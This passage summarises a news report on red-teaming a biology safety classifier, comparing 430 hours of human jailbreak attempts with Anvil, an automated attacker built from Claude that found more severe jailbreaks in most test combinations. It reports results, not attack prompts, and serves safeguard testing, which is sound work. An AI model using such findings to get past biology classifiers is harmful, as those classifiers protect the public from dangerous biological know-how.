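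The newest test compares people directly with an automated attacker. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from November, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a biology classifier. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil, an automated attacker that Anthropic built from Claude, found more severe jailbreaks than people did in 23 of 24 test combinations and tied in the other. The comparison is fair only if both had similar access to the system. Even so, the human test alone would have greatly understated what an attacker could do, and people may already have lost the advantage they had over automated attacks in 2025 in this setting.
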